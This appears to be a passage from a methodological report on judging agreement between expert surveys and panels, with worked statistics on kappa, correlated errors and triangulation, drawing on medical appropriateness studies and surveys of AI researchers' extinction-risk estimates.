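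A funder with money for three risks may care more about how many risks appear in both surveys' top three. The earlier survey's top three are A, B and C, and the new survey's are B, A and D, so two match. Random orders would match at least two 29% of the time. This measure, the top-*k* overlap, also depends heavily on the cut-off *k*. The two surveys share no risks in the top one, two in the top two, two in the top three and four in the top four. A team should therefore choose *k* to fit the decision at hand, for example by setting it to the number of projects that a funder can pay for.

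Some Delphi reports give Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the members of one panel agree with each other, not how far two panels agree. In *Development of an evidence-based pressure injury prevention care bundle for home-care settings*, a Delphi study of measures to prevent bedsores, *W* was 0.321 among 21 experts in the first round and 0.388 among 20 in the second. These values are low, but a second panel of similar experts could still produce much the same ranking. The first-round value corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.29 between two experts. If the experts answered independently, the average rankings of two such panels would correlate at about 0.9, because individual differences largely cancel in an average.

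Conversely, two Delphi panels can each reach near-agreement on a different figure. The only direct way to measure agreement between panels is to run more than one.

### Medical panels that differed only in their members

Medical researchers have done this more carefully than most foresight researchers, whose repeated panels usually also differed in date or composition. The medical studies concern the appropriateness method, which RAND developed with the University of California, Los Angeles, to identify unnecessary operations and necessary ones that patients do not get.

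*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains the procedure. Researchers review the medical literature and write a long list of clinical scenarios, each describing a patient by symptoms, history and test results. Panel members receive the review and the list, and rate each scenario from 1 (the expected harms of the operation greatly outweigh its benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They first rate the scenarios alone at home, then meet for a day or two to see how everyone rated, discuss their disagreements and rate again. A median rating of 1 to 3 means the operation is inappropriate for that scenario, and 7 to 9 means it is appropriate, unless the members disagree too much.

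Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran this procedure with three parallel panels each for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy. Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew nine people for each panel by stratified random sampling, so that every panel had a similar mix of specialties. The three panels for each operation rated the same scenarios independently, so any difference between them had to come from the individuals or from what happened in their meetings.

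The researchers reduced the ratings to yes-or-no classifications and compared the panels in pairs:

| Classification | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The first row has the highest percentages but almost the lowest kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that panels would reach by chance:

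κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two panels classify 1,000 scenarios and each labels 55 as inappropriate. Both label the same 30, and each labels another 25 on its own. They agree on 95% of the full list, because neither labels the other 920, but they agree on 30 of the 80 scenarios that at least one panel labels inappropriate. Two panels that each picked 55 scenarios at random would agree on about 89.6% of the list, mostly scenarios that neither picked. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896), or 0.52. These invented numbers reproduce the first row of the table, and working backwards from the published figures with the usual formula gives about the same share of inappropriate scenarios.

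For necessary revascularization, the same calculation implies that the scenarios divided roughly one third to two thirds. Chance agreement was only about 55%, so 92% agreement was much more impressive. Chance agreement can also be high when a risk survey sorts risks by a threshold. If two panels each place two of 24 risks above the threshold, they will agree on at least 20 risks even if they choose completely different ones.

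Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, or roughly a factor of two, between panels, and the proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients, but doctors should not rely on them alone to decide how to treat an individual.

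Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*, reviewed 37 studies of the method and found kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between panels. Both ends of that range also appear in the 1998 results, and Shekelle is a co-author of the review, so it probably adds little new evidence about changing the panel. The review also reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 when researchers repeated the ratings to test their stability over time, though partly for different operations. As with the US households asked twice about financial risk, some of the disagreement between panels may be ordinary inconsistency.

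### Panels with a different mix of people

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared three deliberately different panels. One consisted entirely of ophthalmologists, one was a mixed group of specialties that met in person, and one was a mixed group that answered by post. They rated 2,894 scenarios, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. This measure of agreement gives partial credit for near misses, such as "uncertain" against "appropriate". The researchers then matched 1,020 real operations to the scenarios.

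| Panel | Scenarios classed as inappropriate | Real operations classed as inappropriate | Real operations classed as appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 0.4% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Mixed, met in person | 6.6% | 1.9% | 92% |
| Mixed, by post | 7.3% | 3.5% | 70% |

The two mixed panels judged the scenarios similarly, and the ophthalmologists judged them differently. For the real operations, the postal panel's approval rate differed from the other two, while the ophthalmologists and the panel that met in person approved the same proportion. This is probably because few of the real patients resembled the scenarios on which those two panels disagreed, since 259 scenarios were enough to describe all 1,020 operations. The measured agreement between two panels therefore depends on which cases they judge. Two surveys about AI could likewise agree on a list of familiar risks and disagree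 on a list with more speculative ones.

The ophthalmologists' leniency fits a wider pattern. Fitch and colleagues report that panels from a single discipline approve more operations than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform the operation give the highest ratings and primary care doctors the lowest. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) measured the difference in a panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries, who rated 842 scenarios. For angioplasty, which widens an artery with a balloon and which cardiologists usually perform, the surgeons' average ratings were 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists', depending on the condition. For bypass surgery, they were 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. A one-point difference can move a median from 7 to 6, which changes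 the verdict from appropriate to uncertain.

Feedback between rounds can hide or preserve such differences. In a randomised trial, *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings in a two-round Delphi survey* (1999), Stephen Campbell and colleagues asked British family doctors and health service managers to rate 240 possible measures of the quality of primary care. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned the members of each profession to see either everyone's first ratings or only their own profession's. The managers gave higher ratings overall, and people who saw both professions' ratings were influenced by the other profession.

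One nursing study found high agreement that is hard to interpret. In *The Delphi technique*, Duffield (1993) asked two panels of registered nurses, who were managers or taught management, to rate 168 competencies that a first-line nurse manager might need. Duffield set the rules in advance, which few Delphi researchers did. A competency stayed on the list if its average rating reached 3.00, and a panel had reached consensus once no more than 10% of the competencies crossed that line between rounds. The two panels made the same decision on 156 of the 168 competencies, or 93%.

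The significance of the 93% match depends on how many competencies each panel kept. If each kept half the list, the match gives a kappa of 0.86. If each kept 95%, the kappa is only about 0.25, because two panels that approve nearly everything would agree on most items by chance. Both panels also started from the same list, so the result does not show whether they would have thought of the same competencies unprompted.

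### From clinical cases to rare events

These studies suggest that parallel panels of well-chosen experts reach a kappa between 0.5 and 0.8. Two panels forecasting a pandemic or an AI catastrophe may not agree as closely.

One reason is the evidence available to the panels. Because the method gave better results for heart operations than for hysterectomy, Fitch and colleagues conjecture that it may be most reliable when the panel can extrapolate from solid research and judge by fairly objective outcomes. Doctors on a heart panel have read many of the same trials and have seen whether patients recover. Later research can also test their judgement. In 1984, when only one randomised trial of an operation on the neck arteries existed, a panel rated the possible reasons for performing it. Six later trials confirmed its ratings for 44 of those reasons and refuted none. Forecasters of a first-ever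 catastrophe have no comparable cases to learn from, and each may reason from a different analogy.

Agreement also depends on the answer scale. Medical panels rate from 1 to 9, and researchers reduce the ratings to two or three categories, so medians of 7 and 9 both count as "appropriate". Probabilities of rare events can differ by several orders of magnitude. If one panel thought an event had a 0.1% chance and another thought 1%, both might tick "very unlikely" and would count as agreeing perfectly, even though their probabilities would justify very different spending.

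Margins in percentage points fail for the same reason. With a margin of 10 points, 0.5% and 5% count as equal, although the second is ten times the first. Altman and Bland warn that *p*-values can also mislead where risks are small, because the intervals are likely to be wide. For rare events, it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio, such as a factor of two, and compare the logarithms of the answers.

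The necessary panel size depends on how much individual answers vary. The calculation here assumes that they typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, which is a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. For comparison, Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI have a standard deviation of about 0.7 on this scale, and their three for an alien invasion about 2.8. Under these assumptions, the medians of two parallel panels of nine will differ by more than a factor of 13 about one time in 20, even though the panels differ only in who happened to be on them. With 100 people in each panel, that factor falls to 2.2. To have an 80% chance of showing that two panels' geometric means agree within a factor of two, a team would need about 190 respondents in each panel, whereas nine doctors were enough to classify heart operations.

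## What agreement can establish

If the underwriters' answers pass an equivalence test against those of the earlier AI experts, the team will know that the two groups hold similar opinions. The team would also like to infer that those opinions are right. The usual argument is that two groups that tend to make different mistakes will rarely make the same one, so an answer they both give is more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on how independent the groups' mistakes are.

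### Two surveys that agree

Suppose that half of 1,000 conclusions about risks are true, and that a survey supports 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. It then supports 400 true conclusions and 150 false ones, so a conclusion it supports has a 73% chance of being true. A second survey of the same quality, with independent errors, would support 320 of those 400 and 45 of those 150, so a conclusion that both surveys support has an 88% chance of being true.

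Suppose that the second survey repeats the first survey's result with probability 0.6, perhaps because both groups rely on the same report, and is otherwise independent. It then supports 92% of the 400 true conclusions (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) and 72% of the 150 false ones (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3).

| Surveys that support the conclusion | True conclusions | False conclusions | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
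| One | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Two, independent | 320 | 45 | 88% |
| Two, partly dependent | 368 | 108 | 77% |

The partly dependent surveys both support 476 conclusions, compared with 365 for the independent ones. Shared error therefore makes this kind of agreement more common and less informative.

The starting probability matters too. If only 5% of the conclusions were true, the three figures in the last column would be 12%, 27% and 15%. Agreement between two independent surveys would raise the probability from 5% to 27%, but the conclusion would still probably be false.

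Agreement can even count against a conclusion. Suppose the second survey is independent of the first when the conclusion is true but always repeats the first survey's mistake when it is false. Both surveys then support 320 true conclusions and 150 false ones, so the chance of truth is 68%, lower than with one survey. This case is extreme, but it shows that the value of agreement depends mostly on how the two groups come to make the same mistakes.

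### How many independent surveys two are worth

Averages follow a similar pattern. Suppose two surveys estimate the cost of solar power in 2030, and each survey's average misses the true cost by an error with variance σ². If the two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of the two results has an error variance of σ²(1 + *r*)/2. With *n* independent surveys, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting these equal gives:

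*n* = 2/(1 + *r*)

At *r* = 0.6, two surveys are worth 1.25 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this loss of information for any number of sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Broomell and Budescu (2009) explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that, by Clemen and Winkler's result, *J* equally correlated sources are worth *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many sources a team adds. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling for experts who state probabilities.

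| Correlation of errors | Two surveys are worth | Any number of surveys is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The errors of two surveys tend to be more correlated when the surveys are large. Suppose a misleading phrase shifts both groups' averages by the same amount, typically 8 percentage points, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 respondents per survey, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the shared error accounts for 64/(64 + 16), or 80%, of the error variance. With 100 respondents, the noise falls to 2 points and the shared error's portion rises to 94%. Each larger survey is more accurate, but two of them together provide only as much information as 1.03 independent surveys of the same size.

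The team would not notice the shared error by comparing the results, because subtracting one from the other cancels it. The two larger surveys would typically differ by less than 3 points even though both were off from the true value by about 8. To estimate *r*, the team needs questions with known answers to check whether the two groups tend to err in the same direction.

Broomell and Budescu report correlations between individual experts. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between answers, which are only a rough guide to the correlation between errors, because experts who are usually right will also give similar answers.

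A less accurate second group can be the better choice if its forecasts are less correlated with the first group's. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Hogarth for the correlation between the average of several forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose the first group's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. Averaging them with forecasts from an equally accurate group that correlate at 0.8 with the first group's raises the figure to 0.63. Averaging them with forecasts that correlate at only 0.5 with the outcomes, but at 0.3 with the first group's, raises it to 0.68.

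### A vote among methods

Heesen and colleagues treat sources as voters. Their model concerns a scholar who, like Du Bois with his household incomes, does not know which of several methods to trust. Suppose there are four income brackets and three methods, and each method has a 1/3 chance of picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. A scholar who relies on one method is right a third of the time. A scholar who takes the bracket that most methods pick, and guesses among the three picks when they all differ, is right 29/81 of the time, or about 36%:

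- All three methods are right with probability 3/81.
- Exactly two are right with probability 18/81.
- Exactly one is right, and the other two pick different wrong brackets, with probability 24/81. The scholar then guesses correctly a third of the time, which adds 8/81.

If each method is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and the methods produce their answers independently, adding more methods raises the chance of a correct answer towards certainty.

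A gain from 33% to 36% is small, but the amount of agreement also shows how much to trust each answer. In this example, the chosen bracket is right 53% of the time when all three methods agree, 39% when two agree, and 27% when all three differ.

A team that compares its survey with one earlier elicitation has only two answers. If it tosses a coin whenever they differ, it is right a third of the time overall, the same as with one method. But it is right 43% of the time when the answers match and 30% of the time when they differ, so the team can be more confident when they match.

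Heesen and colleagues leave open how strongly methods can be correlated before the benefit disappears. They suggest counting two methods as one if they almost always give the same answer. A shared bias can do more damage than a loss of independence. If each method has a 30% chance of picking the right bracket and a 40% chance of picking one particular wrong bracket, that wrong bracket will almost certainly be the most common answer once there are enough methods.

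### Separating the sources of error

Kuorikoski and Marchionni explain why two sources would make independent mistakes by looking at what causes each set of data. If different processes produce the data, a disturbance or bias in one should not make an error in the other more likely. Researchers can then treat the thing they are studying as the likely common cause of the matching results. In probabilistic terms, once we know whether a conclusion is true, learning whether one source got it right should not change how likely it is that the other did. The 88% in the first table depends on this condition.

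Kuorikoski and Marchionni do not require two sources to be completely independent. Replication and calibration against known results can help researchers identify errors the sources share.

Two sources can also be independent for one purpose but not another. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare two kinds of brain scan, one tracking oxygen in the blood and the other the currents produced when neurons communicate. Because the physical processes differ, agreement between the scans is good evidence that a brain area is active. It is weaker evidence of what the person is thinking or doing, because inferring this from either scan relies on the same hypotheses about which area does what.

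Two separately recruited panels have independent sampling errors, so if both give a median of 5%, that is good evidence about opinion in the groups they came from. If both groups formed their opinion by reading the same forecast, the match is much weaker evidence about the risk.

Agreement may also increase confidence in the methods. Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that agreement supports the result more strongly when researchers already know that the methods are fairly reliable. When both the result and the methods are in doubt, perhaps for similar reasons, agreement is not good evidence for the result. Researchers also cannot use one match to show that a survey method works and then cite that success as further support for the result.

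### Hudson's objections

The philosopher Robert Hudson rejects this reasoning in *Seeing Things*. He argues that if one method is reliable, scientists do not need the others, and if none is reliable, adding more unreliable methods does not help. By this argument, a team would have no reason to survey underwriters as well, whether its expert elicitation was good or poor.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that reliability comes in degrees. The surveys in the first example are mediocre, since they support 30% of false conclusions, yet a second independent survey that agrees with the first raises the probability that the conclusion is true from 73% to 88%. A critical review of *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a medical example. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less trusted type find that it raises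 the risk by 1%. A doctor should not ignore the ten studies just because the trial used the better method.

Heesen and colleagues grant Hudson much more and still find a benefit from voting. They suppose that one of three methods is always right and the other two guess among four answers. A scholar who knows which method is perfect should use it alone. Without that knowledge, a scholar who picks a method at random is right half the time, while the vote is right 9/16 of the time. If the best method is right only a third of the time, the vote is still slightly better than a random choice (41/144 against 40/144). But these calculations still depend on the methods' errors being independent, so the worry about shared error remains.

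Hudson's other main objection concerns independence. He argues that if agreement is valuable because two reports are independent once the truth is known, then one witness could confirm her own statement by repeating it. The reviewer replies that the repeated statement is not independent in this sense, because once we know that a witness has said something, it is certain that she has said it, whether or not it is true. We could not be certain that a second witness would say the same thing.

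Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that researchers can sometimes triangulate with a single method. Taking fresh random samples is the best way to estimate a population's average, provided the sampling is unbiased. Repeating a survey with a new sample is therefore a sound way to find out what a population thinks, but it does not correct the population's mistakes about the risk.

Hudson also disputes the history, concluding from several cases that the scientists were not triangulating. One case is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Philosophers often cite this work as a model of triangulation because Perrin obtained similar values in many ways. Hudson holds that the other measurements served to test Perrin's main method. Heesen and colleagues respond with a case that Hudson does not discuss, in which they say Du Bois did combine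 methods as a vote.

A survey team can use the targeted testing that Hudson recommends without accepting his whole argument. In targeted testing, scientists collect independent evidence that addresses a specific doubt about a method. AI Impacts tested one such doubt, that worried people had inflated the result, by looking separately at respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines. A second survey that repeats every question may cost far more and not test any particular doubt.

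### When only the respondents change

Many second surveys give the same questionnaire to different people. An example from physics shows what agreement between such surveys can rule out. Physicists explain the jiggling of pollen particles suspended in water by collisions with molecules. If researchers see the same movement with several types of pollen, they can rule out a peculiarity of one type as the cause, but not a force found in all pollen or an effect of the liquid. Kuorikoski and Marchionni count this as a robustness test, but not as a model case of triangulation, which would vary as many relevant causes as possible.

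If underwriters and AI experts answer the same questionnaire and agree, the result probably does not come from something peculiar to AI experts, such as a professional interest in making AI seem important. It could still come from a leading question that affects both groups.

Adding a new instrument may not remove the problem either. Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss experiments in which people share money or punish unfair players in a game while a scanner records their brain activity. If some artificial feature of the game causes the behaviour, it may also cause the brain activity, so agreement between the two does not show that the players care about fairness. A team that interviews its underwriters but reads out the old questions may have the same problem.

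One finding seems to favour changing the people rather than the method, but it may not carry over to a second large survey. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* measured the gains from averaging assessments of a correlation from several experts, several methods or both, and found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods. This makes sense when the starting point is one expert, because individual errors vary a lot and partly cancel in an average. A survey of 272 people has already averaged out much of that variation, so the remaining error is more likely to come from the questionnaire or from information that the respondents share.

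### How two expert groups come to share errors

Two panels with no members in common can still share errors, for example because their members have read the same sources. Broomell and Budescu quote Morris's explanation that most experts in a field rely on roughly the same data, read the same public reports and discuss each other's hypotheses. If an influential report overestimates how fast a technology is spreading, two panels that trust it may both overestimate the risk.

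Experts' opinions can still be correlated when they read different sources. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus random error. In their model, the correlation between cues is a central factor in how closely experts' opinions are correlated. Suppose underwriters look only at insurance claims and AI researchers only at test scores, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.7. If neither group adds random error, their opinions will also have a correlation of 0.7.

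Experts who learned the same methods may also make the same mistakes. They may extrapolate the same trend, leave out the same variable or use the same faulty statistical model. Choosing experts from different employers or countries does not remove this problem if they all took much the same course.

Two studies can leave out the same experts because of how they recruit. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized recruitment for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. She pointed out that AI Impacts had widened its list of venues but still had not included the main conferences on AI and ethics. A second survey that recruits from other technical conferences could reach thousands of new people and still miss the specialists who attend those ethics conferences.

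People also decide for themselves whether to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined. Mitchell did not reply to her invitation because she generally ignores strangers' requests for more work. She suspects such surveys attract more junior people and those keen to make their views known. If busy senior people are missing from both surveys, the two groups may look more alike than they are, as when sceptics drop out of two Delphi panels.

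AI Impacts has evidence against some forms of self-selection. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%. This does not cover people who never began the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common this motive was.

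Finally, both groups may be answering the same misleadingly worded questions. Dietterich objected that some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. As with the loosely worded Delphi questions that Sackman criticised, two panels could agree while imagining different disasters.

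The answer format can have the same effect. Members of the public who had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave far lower extinction estimates as odds than as percentages. AI Impacts doubts that the percentage format explains its own median of 5%. It argues that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable point about rounding, but it does not show that respondents would have given 5% after reading about lightning. Giving half of a second panel the other format could settle the question.

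### Do AI researchers have special knowledge of the future?

Comparing experts with underwriters seems to assume that at least one group knows something about the risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, hides their uncertainty and the diversity of their concerns. They also cite sociological research suggesting that people who work closely with a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed.

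A survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2024 did not ask for forecasts of this kind. Invitations went to 99,516 people with papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before formal publication, and the analysis covered 4,260 responses. An open question asked what one thing about AI worried respondents most. Malicious use came first, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

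These answers are consistent with the AI Impacts median of 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys show that researchers may take an extreme risk seriously even if it is not their main concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found agreement between researchers and the British public. The researchers chose the same top three harms as the public had in a 2023 survey: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of harms from the public survey, so neither group could choose a harm that was missing from it.

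The open question is a partial check on whether the list shaped the results. Misinformation also ranked high in the open answers, so its prominence among researchers holds with either method. Privacy and training data, the closest categories to the use of data without consent, accounted for only 4.0% and 1.1% of those answers. The agreement about data may therefore depend more on the list than the agreement about misinformation does.

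The respondents to this survey also selected themselves, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 14% of those invited reached the last question.

AI Impacts does not claim that its forecasts are very reliable. It notes that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's combined estimate could still be good. It gives two reasons for asking for forecasts anyway. People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and a survey can test this. Policymakers also have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than one official's unstated assumptions.

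The first reason holds up well against the objection, because researchers do have special knowledge of their own opinions. The second depends on whether they forecast better than other people, and agreement with underwriters cannot establish that. If the two groups give the same answer, both may be well informed, or both may be repeating what they have read in the news. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risks carefully, and would prefer to fund detailed research on each risk. AI Impacts says its results are better used as a reason for such research than as exact numbers to act on.

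### What a team can claim when two surveys agree

The claims in this list are ordered from best supported to least supported. Each one requires more assumptions about the respondents, the questions or the risk than the one before it.

1. The change of respondents made no difference larger than the margin. For this, the team needs matched questions and a successful equivalence test. The claim can be correct even if everyone in both surveys is wrong about the risk.
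2. Other people from the same two populations would give similar answers. This also requires samples that represent those populations.
3. The result does not come from a bias found in only one of the groups. Agreement with underwriters counts against the idea that career interests explain the AI experts' answers, but only if the underwriters have no similar interest of their own. It does not count against a bias that both groups have.
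4. The risks are in roughly the right order. Agreement supports this only if the groups' errors are partly independent and their answers contain some real information. A format that raises every estimate by the same factor would leave the order intact, but favouring familiar risks over unfamiliar ones would not.
5. The estimated levels are roughly right. The same conditions apply, and now a format that doubles every answer matters as well. Changing the wording or the method in one survey would make agreement on the levels more persuasive.
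6. The conclusion is true. Agreement can raise the probability of this, but it cannot show how reliable the respondents are. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert judgements on questions with known answers and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

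## What disagreement can establish

If the underwriters' average differs from the earlier experts' by more than the equivalence margin, the gap could come from who answered, what the team asked, when it asked, or chance. Some of these causes would not count against the earlier conclusion, so the gap alone is not enough for the team to report that the conclusion did not hold up.

It also matters what the earlier study claimed. Suppose it found that AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 24% on average. Readers may take this as a claim about opinion or as a claim about the risk itself, and a gap affects the two differently:

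| Source of the gap | "AI experts answer 24% on average" | "The risk is about 24%" |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Still stands | Weaker, if the new people know as much about the risk |
| Different question | Still stands for the old question | Weaker, if both questions describe the same event |
| Later date | Still stands as a record of past opinion | Weaker, if people have learned something relevant since |
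| Chance | Uncertain, if the earlier panel was small | Unchanged |

To contradict the claim about opinion, the team would need to ask new experts of the same type the same question at roughly the same date, and get answers that differ by more than chance could explain. No result from a survey of underwriters could contradict it.

When experts disagree widely among themselves, the averages of two panels can differ greatly by chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 question about whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. That spread suggests a standard deviation of roughly 38 percentage points. If two panels of 20 people came from such a population, the difference between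 their averages would have a standard error of 12 points, so a 20-point gap would not be surprising.

### Separating the mix of respondents from changed answers

Two surveys can disagree because people of the same type answered differently, or because one survey included more people of a worried type. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition separates these effects by splitting the difference between two averages into a composition effect and a remainder from different answers within each type. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the original method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each applied a regression version to wage gaps in 1973.

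Let *p* be the share of respondents who belong to a type and *m* their average answer, with 1 for the earlier survey and 2 for the new one. Adding up over all types:

gap = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2 + Σ (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

The first sum, the composition effect, multiplies each type's change in share by that type's average answer across the two surveys. The second sum multiplies each type's change in answer by its average share.

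Suppose safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI, made up 70% of the earlier panel but only 20% of the new one:

| | Earlier share | Earlier mean | New share | New mean | Points from the mix | Points from changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 70% | 30% | 20% | 26% | 0.5 × 28 = 14.0 | 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 |
| Other researchers | 30% | 10% | 80% | 8% | −0.5 × 9 = −4.5 | 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 |
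| Everyone | 100% | 24% | 100% | 11.6% | 9.5 | 2.9 |

The overall average fell from 24% to 11.6%. Of that 12.4-point drop, 9.5 points come from a change in the mix and 2.9 from changed answers.

The split depends somewhat on the weights. Weighting the change in mix by the earlier averages gives a composition effect of 10 points, and weighting it by the new averages gives 9. Kitagawa's version takes the midpoint. When the choice of weights makes a larger difference than this, a team should publish both results.

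A simpler check is to reweight the new survey to the old mix of respondents. If 70% of the new respondents had been safety researchers, the average would have been 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 8, or 20.6%, which is 3.4 points below the earlier result. The old mix may still not represent the field. If safety researchers were only 5% of the field, the earlier answers would imply an average of 11% for the field and the new answers 8.9%. Both headline figures would then be too high, and the earlier one would be much further off.

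Changes in the mix of experts can even reverse the direction of a result. Suppose safety researchers had moved from 30% to 34% and the others from 10% to 12%. With the new mix, the overall average would still fall from 24% to 16.4%, and a newspaper could wrongly report that experts had become less worried.

The decomposition can only adjust for types that both surveys recorded, so if the new safety researchers are students and the earlier ones were professors, any effect of seniority counts as a change in answers. The effects of new wording, the passage of time and noise also count as changes in answers. If 60 people answered the earlier survey and 200 the new one, and individual answers within each type have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 2.9 points attributed to changed answers have a margin of error of about 6.6 points. The team would then have no good evidence that respondents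 of either type had changed their minds. The method also requires means, because the median of a whole sample is not a weighted average of its subgroups' medians.

### Two surveys of AI risk researchers in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was about 40% and the median 30%.

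Another team surveyed similar people that year and asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its 75 respondents gave an average of 23% and a median of 10%. The gap is puzzling because this team's definition was the broader one, so consistent respondents should have given it a higher probability. It included deliberate misuse of AI, and even futures that fall far short of humanity's potential because people use AI too little.

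After a member of that team offered an explanation, Bensinger broke down his own results by employer:

| Respondents to Bensinger's survey | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| No employer named | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 22 | 28% | 26% |

MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the 75-person survey. Excluding MIRI staff lowers Bensinger's average from 40% to 35%, which removes 5 points of the 17-point gap. Also excluding people who named no employer lowers it to 28%, only 5 points above the other survey.

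The composition effect is hard to estimate. Some of the 17 people without a named employer may have worked at MIRI, but dropping all 17 makes the comparison unfair, because the other survey's average includes 32 people without a named employer. If answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance could easily explain a remaining gap of 5 points but probably not one of 12. Fully separating the composition effect from other differences would require averages by employer from both surveys.

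The two teams also invited different sets of organisations. Four groups received both surveys, but the 75-person survey also went to many smaller groups and not to OpenAI or DeepMind. The absence of OpenAI staff does not explain its lower average, since the OpenAI staff who answered Bensinger's survey averaged only 21%.

Bensinger also suspected that the answer format affected the results. He had asked for a probability, while the other team offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents may infer from such a list that low answers are normal. The wording may have mattered as well, because some respondents could have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction alone, despite the definition. One of Bensinger's respondents, who had answered 50%, wrote that a narrower reading of the question would lower the answer to about 15%, a drop twice as large as the gap between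 the surveys.

Both surveys support the conclusion that the median researcher in these circles put the risk at 10% or more. Neither gives a reliable average for the field, and the 75-person survey does not show that Bensinger's respondents were wrong.

### Opinion and sample in the AI Impacts surveys

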